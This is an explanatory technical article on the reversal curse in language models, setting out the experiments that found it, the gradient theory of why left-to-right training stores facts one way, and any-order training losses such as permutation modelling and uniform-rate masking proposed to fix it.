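# Changing the architecture or the training loss to fix the reversal curse and other failures of latent generalisation

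## The reversal curse and latent generalisation

The reversal curse is a language model's failure to retrieve a fact in the reverse of the order in which it was trained on it. A model trained on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may correctly answer "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" but fail on "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" The same model easily answers both questions when the sentence is in its prompt.

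The reversal curse is the best-known example of a broader weakness, which is that models make poor use of facts their training data imply but do not state. Researchers have tried to fix it by adding training text, by letting models reason at length before they answer, and by changing the models' architecture or what they predict during training. Changes to the architecture or prediction task work on several small tests, but it is much less clear whether they require fewer resources than the other two approaches.

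### How a language model stores a fact

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most large language models are autoregressive: they predict each token from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $L$ tokens is then a product of single predictions, which *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes as

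$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

Here $x^{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$, and $\theta$ for the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine its output. Training looks for weights that make real text probable. It does this by lowering a loss, a single number that measures how bad the predictions are. For next-token prediction the loss is the negative logarithm of the product above:

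$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

A token adds nothing to this sum if the model gave it probability 1, and a lot if the probability was tiny. After each batch of text, the training algorithm computes the gradient, which shows which way to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves the weights slightly in that direction.

In a training statement "A is B", A is the source and B is the target, whichever one a later query gives. A forward query gives the source and asks for the target. A reverse query gives the target and asks for the source. The loss on "A is B" falls as the probability of B after A rises, but it has no term for the probability of A after B.

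Most language models are transformers, networks in which each position in the text gathers information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. Under causal attention, a position can use only itself and earlier positions. Next-token prediction needs this restriction because later positions contain the tokens to be predicted. Under bidirectional attention, a position can use the text on both sides. BERT, an older Google model, uses bidirectional attention and is trained to predict hidden tokens from all the others.

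Developers first train a model on a very large, general collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and experimenters usually add new facts to a model this way. When the model answers a question, it can use a fact stored in its weights during training or one given in the prompt, the text it responds to. Attention can look up a fact in the prompt without changing the weights, and learning from the prompt in this way is called in-context learning. Research on the reversal curse and latent generalisation is about the differences between these two ways of using a fact.

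### The experiments behind the name

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *The Reversal Curse*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li independently found the same failure in models they trained from scratch, and published a few days later.

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate fictitious celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", so that no pretraining text could contain the facts about them. Every training sentence put the name before the description for 30 of these people and after it for another 30. A last group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to hint that facts can be stated in either order. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases per order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on this data and tested them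 with questions and sentence openings that were not in it.

When the question followed the training order, the largest model (175 billion weights) gave the right description for a name 50.0% of the time and the right name for a description 96.7% of the time. Part of this gap arises because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. When the question reversed the training order, accuracy was 0.0% and 0.1%.

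A score of zero can hide partial learning, because the correct name may have become much more probable without becoming the most probable. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log-probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a randomly chosen wrong name. They found no statistically significant difference in any of twelve fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes, so training on "A is B" had no detectable effect on the probability of A given B. In eleven of the models, the wrong name was slightly more probable on average.

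That finding is stronger than the zero result. It is also odd, because in ordinary text, a corpus that links a name to a description in one order is more likely to contain the reversed sentence too. A learner that had learned this pattern would raise the probability of the reversed sentence at least a little.

The group tried to remove the effect by varying the training settings, repeating the test on Llama-7b (an open model from Meta), and enlarging the dataset from about 3,600 documents to 40,000. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero. They also fine-tuned Llama models on instructions. Models trained on instructions of the form "answer this question with this answer" later answered the questions correctly more than 80% of the time. When the instructions gave the answer before the question, accuracy fell below 7%, which the researchers attributed to chance.

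In a control that put the statement in the prompt, GPT-3 models of all four sizes reversed it correctly in 100% of cases, except for one score of 96.67% from the smallest model. The reversal curse therefore does not come from an inability to reverse a statement.

A second experiment tested GPT-4, then a leading model, on real people. The researchers asked it to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of child and parent. When asked to name the child of each of these parents, it answered correctly for only 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son.

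GPT-4's widely cited scores, 79% for naming a celebrity's parent and 33% for naming the parent's celebrity child, call for more caution than the results on fictitious celebrities. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data. The test used only pairs that GPT-4 could already answer in one direction. OpenAI may have fine-tuned the model to withhold information about private individuals, and small changes to the prompt might have raised the 33% score. However, the child question was scored generously, since one correct answer in ten attempts was enough, and Llama-1 models without any such privacy training showed the same gap. Berglund and colleagues only tentatively attribute the gap to the reversal curse. That is still the plausible explanation, because biographies of famous people name their parents, and few texts start from the parent.

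The same reasoning suggests that well-known facts escape the curse. They occur on the web in every possible order, so a model can learn both directions separately and appear to have reversed one of them. A model can't do this for rare facts, which don't appear in every order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue from Zipf's law (a few things occur very often in text, and most things hardly ever) that the problem would persist even in a model trained on the entire internet.

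### Latent generalisation

Latent generalisation means using the weights to answer a question whose answer follows from the training data but isn't stated in it. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, take the term from animal psychology. Blodgett (1929) and Tolman (1948) studied rats in mazes. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty walked past food and water without touching them. When the same rats later entered the maze hungry or thirsty, they headed straight for the food or water they needed, which showed that they had learned where it was before they had any use for it.

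Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability, because training writes into the weights what the current task calls for and little else. Their example is a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" and then asked one of two questions, with or without that sentence in the prompt:

| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence only in the training data |
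|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

The three correct cells show that the model stored the fact and can reverse a sentence. It fails only when it has to combine the two. In a test on invented entities, a transformer that the group trained from scratch showed the same pattern, scoring high on the components and close to zero on reversing facts stored in its weights.

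The definition of latent generalisation covers more than reversals. Suppose one training document states that dogs are mammals, and another that mammals are warm-blooded. "Are dogs warm-blooded?" is then a latent question. It is a syllogism and also a multi-hop question, meaning one that needs two or more separately stored facts. A multi-hop question need not involve a reversal. Given "Plato taught Aristotle" and "Aristotle taught Alexander", the question "Whom did Plato's pupil teach?" follows the training order at both steps. A model may still fail on it, because it must retrieve one fact and use it to retrieve the next. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) groups reversal and composition together as cases in which a model learns facts without propagating their consequences.

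Lampinen and colleagues add a case that involves almost no logic. They trained a transformer on many small codebooks, each of which maps input symbols to output symbols. The model could recite a codebook, and it could encode a message when the codebook was in the prompt. When it had to encode from memory, it failed on exactly those symbols that had appeared in the codebook's definition but never in a worked encoding. The table above describes this result and the Plato example equally well.

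The size of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting depends on the task. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. On simple syllogisms, fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance, and prompting did much better than fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning beat chance because some syllogisms happen to agree with plain word association. After "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z", for example, "all X include Z" is a fair guess even without any inference. But when the training text gave only a category's parent category and the test asked for everything that followed from it, putting the data in the prompt barely helped. Performance with the facts in the prompt is therefore a useful but imperfect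 measure of what a model could do with them.

Some failures resemble failures of latent generalisation but fall outside the definition. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes models that complete "The capital of X is" correctly but fail on "The capital of X:". The training text states the answer in that order, but the change of format causes the failure. Earlier training on other facts in several formats largely prevents it. A low score on a latent question may therefore partly reflect ordinary trouble with recall, so careful studies also test forward queries in new wordings.

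### What a reversal score measures

Two papers can report very different reversal scores for similar models and both be right, because the scores depend heavily on whether other facts in the training data also lead to the answer. Chaudhry and colleagues call a reversal strict if no chain of other trained facts leads to the answer, and non-strict if one does. Reversals about the fictitious celebrities are strict, because only one fact links Daphne Barrington to her film and a model must either invert it or guess. Reversals within a taxonomy are often non-strict. Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone scored above chance on reversals within a hierarchy of 110 categories with made-up names. They explain that a model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which is a clue that eagles are birds. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues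 tested this directly. An ordinary transformer did fairly well on reversals and other held-out questions when the data contained strong associations of this kind, but did worse when they were weakened. A good score on non-strict reversals is therefore poor evidence that a model can invert a fact.

The other difference is which other facts the training set contains. A true reversal swaps the two names and also replaces the relation with its inverse. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, write a fact as $(e_1, r, e_2)$ and its reverse as $(e_2, r^{-1}, e_1)$. For example, if $r$ is "wife", then $r^{-1}$ is "husband". To teach the model which relations are inverses, they split the entities into two sets. Training includes every fact about the first set in both directions, but each fact about the second set in only one direction, chosen at random. The test asks for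 the other direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, use the same principle. In one of their four datasets, the training set contains 39,800 of the 40,000 possible statements, and the test set is the 200 missing reversals.

Other studies train only on forward statements. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model trained this way, the part of the weight matrix that would have to hold the reverse facts stays at zero.

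A zero means different things in the two designs. If a model starts from scratch with arbitrary symbols for its relations and never sees a reversed fact, it has no evidence that one symbol is the inverse of another, and no learner could pass the test. A zero is more damning when the model has seen thousands of reversed pairs, because it could have learned the rule from them. The zeros that Coda-Forno and colleagues report for ordinary next-token prediction are of this second kind. The original celebrity experiment also belongs in this category, since it included 30 people in both orders and GPT-3 had already seen many English inverses in pretraining. When a remedy passes a mixed test, the model has likewise learned from reversed versions of other facts, so the result doesn't show how well the remedy would work without them.

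In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail at reversal because they don't understand the inverse relation. They trained small transformers from scratch on invented families, with both directions present for some families and only one for others. After training on "A is the father of B", answering "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but the question is still a forward query because it gives A and asks for B. Under good training conditions, the models answered over 95% of such questions correctly. They were far less accurate on "Who is the father of B?", which requires only retrieval against the training order, not the inverse relation. For people's occupations, which the training text gave in both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical. These results strongly suggest that the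 obstacle is order rather than the meaning of the relation words, but the study used few relations and templated sentences, so it doesn't prove this for large models.

Part of a low reversal score can come from a bias against names that the model was never trained to produce. Lampinen and colleagues reran the celebrity test as a choice among four names, where guessing would score 25%, and their fine-tuned model still scored near zero. It always gave the highest probability to names that had been targets in training, regardless of the description.

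### Three families of remedy

If a model learns facts only in the order it is given, the most direct remedy is to add training data with the order reversed. Golovneva and colleagues train on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen passages intact. Training in both directions doubles the number of training tokens. Lampinen and colleagues have a language model write out reversals and other inferences from the training documents, then add these to the fine-tuning set. Both forms of data augmentation require someone to decide beforehand which implications to spell out.

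The second family of approaches uses extra computation at answer time. A model that writes out intermediate reasoning moves facts from its weights into its context, where it can combine them freely. Current models gain from this even on facts stated outright in training. Dickson (2026) reports in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* that researchers at Google Research and the Technion found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encode 95–98% of the facts tested but fail to recall about a third without extra reasoning. The benefit is less obvious for a strict reversal, because there is no intermediate fact to write down.

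The third family of fixes changes the model's architecture or training loss. Some proposals keep the architecture and alter the loss so that the model also learns to predict earlier tokens from later ones. Others replace left-to-right generation, predict concepts instead of words, or add components that link an entity's roles as source and target. All of them aim to change the model's inductive bias, which is whatever in its design or training makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. Ideally, such a model could be trained on a fact once, in one order, and answer questions about it in either order.

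Chaudhry and colleagues, writing in April 2026, report that training a model to reason about its stored facts helped a great deal where several facts could be chained, but much less on strict reversals. They suspect that the remaining failures stem from a rigid associative memory, a kind of one-way lookup table, that the transformer architecture and next-token prediction together produce. More computation, during training or at answer time, may address some of the limitations, but they write that stronger inductive biases, new architectures or other loss functions "could provide a more efficient path to obtaining better models".

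This is a hypothesis from the closing discussion of a paper that compares augmentation with reasoning and tests no new architecture or loss. It is awkward to check because the drawbacks of the three approaches appear at different times. Augmentation uses extra tokens once, during training, while reasoning uses them at every answer. A new objective may slow down training or weaken the model on ordinary text, and neither effect shows up in a reversal score. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* also observes that the existing changes to training remain specialised, with one for reversal and another for composition. Even an efficient fix for reversal alone would leave syllogisms and multi-hop questions to be handled separately.

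## Why left-to-right training stores a fact in one direction

The cause is easiest to see in a text of only two tokens, A followed by B. The chain rule of probability gives two ways to write the probability of the pair:

$$p(A, B) = p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(B)\,p(A \mid B)$$

For the true distribution of texts, $p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(B)\,p(A \mid B)$. When A comes before B in the training text, the next-token loss is $-\log p_\theta(A) - \log p_\theta(B \mid A)$, so training fits only the factors on the left side of the equation. The network computes $p_\theta(A \mid B)$ separately, with B as its input, and this probability does not appear in the loss. A model can therefore get the left product exactly right and the right product badly wrong.

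In a sense such a model does contain the missing information, because Bayes' rule recovers it from the factors that training did fit:

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(A)\,p(B \mid A)}{\sum_{A'} p(A')\,p(B \mid A')}$$

But someone would have to run the model once for every candidate source $A'$ and compare the results. A network that reads B and answers immediately doesn't do this.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, extend the argument to texts of any length. A model could predict the $D$ tokens of a text one at a time in $D!$ different orders. Each order gives a product of conditional probabilities, called a factorisation. Let $\sigma(t)$ be the position of the token that comes $t$-th in order $\sigma$. A model trained in order $\sigma_0$ suffers from the factorisation curse if, for some other order $\sigma$,

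$$\prod_t p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)}) \neq \prod_t p_\theta(x_{\sigma_0(t)} \mid x_{\sigma_0(<t)})$$

Taken literally, this condition holds for nearly every trained network, because even a tiny error breaks the equality. It matters when a model is close to optimal in its training order but poor in another.

The definition covers more than reversed sentences. Kitouni and colleagues describe a model that has memorised a database of footballers in which each name comes before the player's attributes. Asked for a player with a certain position and nationality, it may invent one, because it was never trained to predict a name from attributes. Also training on text with every token reversed doesn't solve the problem for names of several tokens. To get from a film to "Daphne Barrington", a model must predict "Daphne" from the film, then "Barrington" from the film and "Daphne", an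 order that is neither left-to-right nor right-to-left.

### From probabilities to weights

Training on "A B" might raise the probability of A given B as a side effect, even though the loss has no term for it, because neural networks often make correct predictions that their loss didn't train directly. Whether this happens depends on how the weights are arranged.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* works this out for a transformer with a single attention layer. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each input token into a list of numbers, a value matrix $W_V$ transforms the list, and an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the result into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplied together, the three make a single table, the storage matrix:

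$$Y = W_U W_V W_E$$

The matrix $Y$ has a column for every input token and a row for every output token. The entry $Y[A,B]$ is how strongly input token B supports output token A. To predict a token, the model adds up the columns for the tokens in its context, weighting each column by the attention its token receives. A softmax then exponentiates the totals and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives the probability of each output token.

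When the model predicts the second token of "A B", its context contains A but not B. If $\beta_A$ is the share of attention that goes to A, the gradients of the loss $\mathcal{L} = -\log p(B \mid A)$ are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y[B,A]} = -\beta_A\,(1 - p(B \mid A)), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y[C,A]} = \beta_A\,p(C \mid A) \ \text{ for } C \neq B$$

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y[C,B]} = 0 \ \text{ for every } C$$

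Training moves each weight against its gradient, which raises the score of B in the column for A and lowers every other score in that column. The column for B does not change, because B was not an input to the prediction. A reverse query takes B as its input, so it depends on this unchanged column.

If the text continues after B, the column for B does change, because B then helps to predict later tokens. By the same formulas, those updates raise the scores of the tokens that follow B and lower the scores of the rest, including A.

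Suppose the vocabulary is just A, B, C and D, and all of $Y$ starts at zero, so that every probability is 1/4. One training step on the prediction of B from A, with a learning rate of 1, gives these two columns:

| Output token | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | 0 |
| B | +0.75 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 | 0 |
| D | −0.25 | 0 |

The probability of B given A is now $e^{0.75} / (e^{0.75} + 3e^{-0.25})$, or about 0.48. It reaches 0.65 after the second step and about 0.99 after a hundred, and tends to 1. The column for B still holds four zeros, so the probability of A given B stays at 1/4 however long training lasts. *A Theoretical Analysis* proves the same result for a vocabulary of any size, with the reverse probability fixed at one divided by the number of tokens.

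### The theorem on weight asymmetry

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, had already proved a version that includes relations. (They are not the Zhu and colleagues who trained models on invented families.) Their facts are three-token sentences, "A → B" or "B ← A", in which the arrows are tokens for a relation and its inverse. Some pairs appear in training in both directions and others in only one, and the model is tested on the missing direction. With a vocabulary of $M$ tokens, the probability of the right answer tends to 1 on the training sentences but is at most $1/M$ on the missing ones, which is no better than a random guess.

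The proof requires a vocabulary much larger than 100, a learning rate below 1 but not too close to zero, and a long enough training run. Its other assumptions matter more, because a remedy might break them:

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| One attention layer, in which the last input token does not attend to itself | A deeper or differently wired network |
| One token per entity, with no token shared between entities | Names built from shared tokens |
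| All weights start at zero | Pretraining |
| Next-token cross-entropy loss, minimised by stochastic gradient descent on one sentence at a time | A loss that includes predicting A with B in view |
| $Y$ is a single matrix whose entries can all vary freely | Separate factors, or a link between an entity's row and its column |
| The training data give each tested fact in one order only | Data augmentation |

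This model can't use the pairs trained in both directions to learn that ← inverts →. The relation is the last input token and does not attend to itself, so the prediction depends on the first entity alone. Each entity also has its own column, and only sentences beginning with that entity change it. The theorem shows that one-way storage follows from the gradient, but it does not establish whether a model able to learn the inverse rule would learn it.

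Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in one direction only. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but over ten runs it did no better than a uniform guess on the missing directions. When one entity was its only input, the network gave the other a large score if the training set included that direction and a score close to zero if it didn't. Depth alone did not remove the asymmetry, although 140 pairs is not much to learn a general rule from.

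The weights don't have to start at zero either. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a simpler model that scores a token $y$ after a token $x$ as $x^\top \Theta y$, where the token vectors are random and fixed and training changes only $\Theta$. Their proof also allows pretrained starting weights, provided that the model starts near chance on the new facts and the token vectors have enough dimensions to be nearly independent.

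Real transformers train a value matrix and an output matrix separately. Theorists often merge them into a single free matrix because the merged model can represent exactly the same functions. But Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found that merging can determine whether a model generalises. Their task, in symbolic form, was to learn which city each of 80 people lives in and which language a quarter of them speak. The test asked for the other people's languages, which follow from their cities. Both versions of a one-layer model fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices passed the test.

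Gradient descent favours a different solution in each version. With a merged matrix, it favours the one with the smallest sum of squared entries, so any entry not needed to fit the training examples stays at zero. With separate matrices, it favours the one whose product has the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. This norm is low for matrices built from a few shared patterns, and filling in an untrained entry can lower it further.

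Real models have separate matrices, but *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* shows that this isn't enough to avoid the reversal curse. The paper proves that forward-only training stores nothing for the reverse query, even with separate matrices, when attention is held fixed. The outcome changes only when the training data also include statements that map each name to itself.

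Zhu and colleagues considered two other fixes and doubted both. One is to constrain the weights so that learning "A → B" also strengthens "B ← A", but this would require finding the right constraint for every pair of relations. The other is a symmetric loss, but this might also teach a model "tall is John" along with "John is tall". A less drastic change is to hide A and train the model to restore it from B, which gives $Y[A,B]$ a direct gradient. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared masking-based objectives on four reversal benchmarks and concluded that models succeed only when they are trained to predict the source, as the gradient argument implies.

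Zhu and colleagues prove that a one-layer model trained separately on "A → B" and "B → C" gives C a probability of at most $1/M$ when asked what follows indirectly from A. The column for A has never had C as its target. Predicting the tokens of each sentence in a different order would not change that, because no sentence contains both A and C. A loss that repairs reversal in this model therefore does not help it answer multi-hop questions.

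Evidence from large models is less direct. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training examples influence a language model's output. Examples with A before B had far more influence on the prediction of B from A than examples in the opposite order. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) compared the query-key matrix, which determines where attention goes, across many pretrained models, including BERT, GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral. The matrix was more symmetric in models trained with bidirectional attention than in autoregressive ones. Training direction therefore affects the weights of full-sized models, but the query-key matrix is different from $Y$, and the study did not test reversal.

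### A bias in how models recall facts

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, argue that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. They fine-tuned six open chat models on Berglund and colleagues' fictitious celebrities, then asked open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. These are the results for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, in per cent. The open-question score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response.

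| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 92.3 | 65.3 |
| Name first | Description | 0.3 | 64.8 |
| Description first | Description | 93.6 | 26.8 |
| Description first | Name | 6.5 | 28.2 |

Models show the reversal curse when they answer open-ended questions. On multiple-choice questions, they can use a fact in both directions if they learned it with the name first. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand that A and B are equivalent.

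One-way storage can explain that result just as well. The options put the candidate names in the prompt, so the model can start from each name, recall its description in the trained direction and compare it with the question. This is the calculation in Bayes' rule with only four candidates. The model that Lampinen and colleagues tested on four names, which scored near zero, apparently did not have the options in its prompt, since the test measured the probability it gave each name as an answer.

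The same ambiguity affects newer evidence for a recall account. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, the study Dickson reported on, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when the models had to produce the answer, but no harder in multiple choice. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the facts are present but the models fail to recall them. However, they count a fact as encoded if the model can complete it from the preceding text, which tests the forward direction. A model that stored a fact only in that direction would pass the test and fail the reverse question.

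The description-first rows are the hardest to explain with the storage account. After training on descriptions followed by names, the model produced the right name for a description almost every time, but picked it from four options at close to the chance rate of 25%. All six models showed this pattern. The multiple-choice question follows the training order, so the link needed to answer it is in the weights.

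Lin and colleagues explain it by a "thinking bias", in which models answer a question about a person by starting from the names in the question and trying to recall facts from there. Facts learned description first are not stored in that direction. To test for this bias, they told four of the fine-tuned models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. Even for facts learned description first, the recalled fact had a name as its subject in 70–99% of cases. One model credited an "underwater symphony" to the wrong person on the list, as if it had started from his name and made up the rest. A measure of which tokens most affected the answer also pointed to the names.

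The bias was hard to remove with training. Training for twenty passes through the data instead of three still left multiple-choice accuracy near chance, and practice questions about other invented people improved answers only about those people. Lin and colleagues did not establish what causes the bias.

The two accounts are compatible, since the recall bias does harm only where the link from name to description is missing, but they lead to different remedies. Lin and colleagues suggest that the most effective fix may be to rewrite all training documents to suit the bias, which for biographies means putting names first. That would help with multiple-choice questions, but the model still couldn't answer open-ended questions that give only the description. Storing each fact in both directions would in principle let a model recall it from either the name or the description. But Lin and colleagues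 report that even models trained on facts presented in both directions mainly master the part that matches the bias.

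## Training losses that predict tokens in any order

The next-token loss on "A B" has no term for the probability of A given B, and the obvious fix is to add one. Any-order objectives do this without requiring labels for which words form A and which form B. They train the model to predict tokens from many different subsets of the other tokens, and with some of those subsets the model has to predict A from B.

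### Averaging over all orders

Permutation language modelling averages the autoregressive loss over every order in which a model could predict the text. For $D$ tokens and an order $\sigma$ drawn at random from the $D!$ possible ones, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLM}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{D} \log p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)})\right]$$

With two tokens there are only two orders:

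$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLM}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log p_\theta(A) + \log p_\theta(B \mid A)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log p_\theta(B) + \log p_\theta(A \mid B)\right]$$

The last term is the one that next-token training lacks.

*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) used this loss to improve reading comprehension and similar skills, four years before the reversal curse was named. It changes the order of prediction but not the text. Each token keeps its original position, and an attention mask hides the tokens that come later in the sampled order. Unlike in an ordinary language model, the next token to predict when the model is given "is a city" could be at any remaining position, and a standard transformer would make the same prediction for all of them. XLNet therefore has a second stream of attention, which receives the position of the token to be predicted but not the token itself.

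In early experiments, training converged slowly when the model predicted every token in a random order. Yang and colleagues therefore trained XLNet to predict only about the last sixth of each order, so it always had most of the passage as context. Kitouni and colleagues object that this may limit what the model stores, because nobody knows in advance which tokens make up a name. The objection seems weaker for short names, because XLNet predicted tokens in runs of one to five, which can cover many names completely.

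### Masking at a fixed rate

BERT's loss involves no orders. Training hides a random set $M$ of tokens, usually 15% of them, and the model predicts each hidden token from the visible ones, $x_{\bar M}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = -\mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\bar M})\right]$$

Masked language modelling (MLM) treats the hidden tokens as independent of each other. In an example from Yang and colleagues, training hides "New" and "York" in "New York is a city". BERT's MLM loss trains the model to predict each hidden word from "is a city" alone, whereas a permutation loss can train it to predict "York" from both "New" and "is a city".

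This loss includes reverse predictions, so it should work if every name is a single token. Kitouni and colleagues give two reasons why it fails on longer names. First, a name may have more tokens than a mask usually hides, so the model can infer the rest of the name from the part that stays visible. Second, when the model generates an answer, it starts with every token of the answer missing, then all but one, and so on, but a model trained at one masking rate has had little training on most of these stages.

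Training on text with all its tokens reversed also fails on names like "Daphne Barrington", because the model learns to predict "Daphne" only when the surname comes before it. Plain reversal can work for one-token names because they have no internal order to reverse.

### Drawing the masking rate at random

Kitouni and colleagues' main proposal, MLM-U, is masked language modelling with a masking rate drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. It follows from the permutation loss in a few lines. A sum over $D$ steps equals $D$ times the average over a randomly chosen step $t$:

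$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLM}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[D \log p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)})\right]$$

At step $t$, $D - t + 1$ tokens remain. Across all orders, each of them is equally likely to come next, so the single prediction can be replaced by the average over all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLM}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{D}{D-t+1} \sum_{\tau \in \sigma(\geq t)} \log p_\theta(x_\tau \mid x_{\sigma(<t)})\right]$$

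The order now matters only through which tokens come before step $t$ and which don't. That is a mask. With $m = D - t + 1$ for the number of hidden tokens, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM-U}} = -\mathbb{E}_{m}\,\mathbb{E}_{|M|=m}\left[\frac{D}{m} \sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\bar M})\right]$$

where $m$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $D$. Compared with BERT's loss, the number of hidden tokens now covers the full range, and the factor $D/m$ stops heavily masked examples from counting for more than lightly masked ones. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) goes through the same steps for models that generate images.

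MLM-U is also the loss of a masked diffusion model. Such models start from a different idea, which is to replace a text's tokens with mask symbols little by little and train a network to undo the damage. Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, proved that the resulting loss equals the any-order one. In their version, training draws a rate $\lambda$ uniformly from 0 to 1, hides each token independently with probability $\lambda$, and divides the loss by $\lambda$. A particular set of $m$ hidden tokens then has the total weight

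$$\int_0^1 \lambda^{m-1}(1-\lambda)^{D-m}\, d\lambda = \frac{(m-1)!\,(D-m)!}{D!}$$

The formula for MLM-U gives the same weight, which is the product of $1/D$ for the choice of $m$, one over the number of sets of size $m$, and $D/m$.

Losses that are equal on average can still train slightly different models, because each gives a different random estimate of the gradient. Ou and colleagues trained one small model with four equivalent losses. On WikiText-103, a standard test text, perplexity ranged from 35.9 to 38.0. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

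The loss can also weight some orders more than others. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) gives each position its own masking schedule and shows that the loss becomes a weighted average over orders. In principle, training could then concentrate on the most useful orders.

Ou and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict tokens in any order will generally assign different probabilities to the same text depending on the order in which it predicts the tokens. The loss brings the model's distribution under each order closer to the true distribution, but it has no term that penalises disagreement between orders.

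### How often a mask poses the reverse query

Suppose a training text has a four-token source followed by a four-token target, and nothing else. A mask poses the full reverse query if it hides all of the source and none of the target. If each token is hidden independently at a rate drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance of this is

$$\int_0^1 \lambda^4 (1-\lambda)^4\, d\lambda = \frac{4!\,4!}{9!} = \frac{1}{630}$$

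Counting gives the same result. The number of hidden tokens is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, so the chance that it is four is 1 in 9. Only one of the 70 ways to choose four tokens out of eight picks exactly the source, which makes the overall chance 1 in 630. If each token is instead hidden at a fixed rate of 15%, the chance is $0.15^4 \times 0.85^4$, or about 1 in 3,800.

To answer the query, the model also has to produce the remaining source tokens one by one, each with the earlier ones in view. Each of these steps has its own mask:

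| Source tokens still hidden, whole target visible | Fixed 15% | Fixed 40% | Uniform rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 in 3,784 | 1 in 301 | 1 in 630 |
| Last three | 1 in 668 | 1 in 201 | 1 in 504 |
| Last two | 1 in 118 | 1 in 134 | 1 in 252 |
| Last one | 1 in 21 | 1 in 89 | 1 in 72 |

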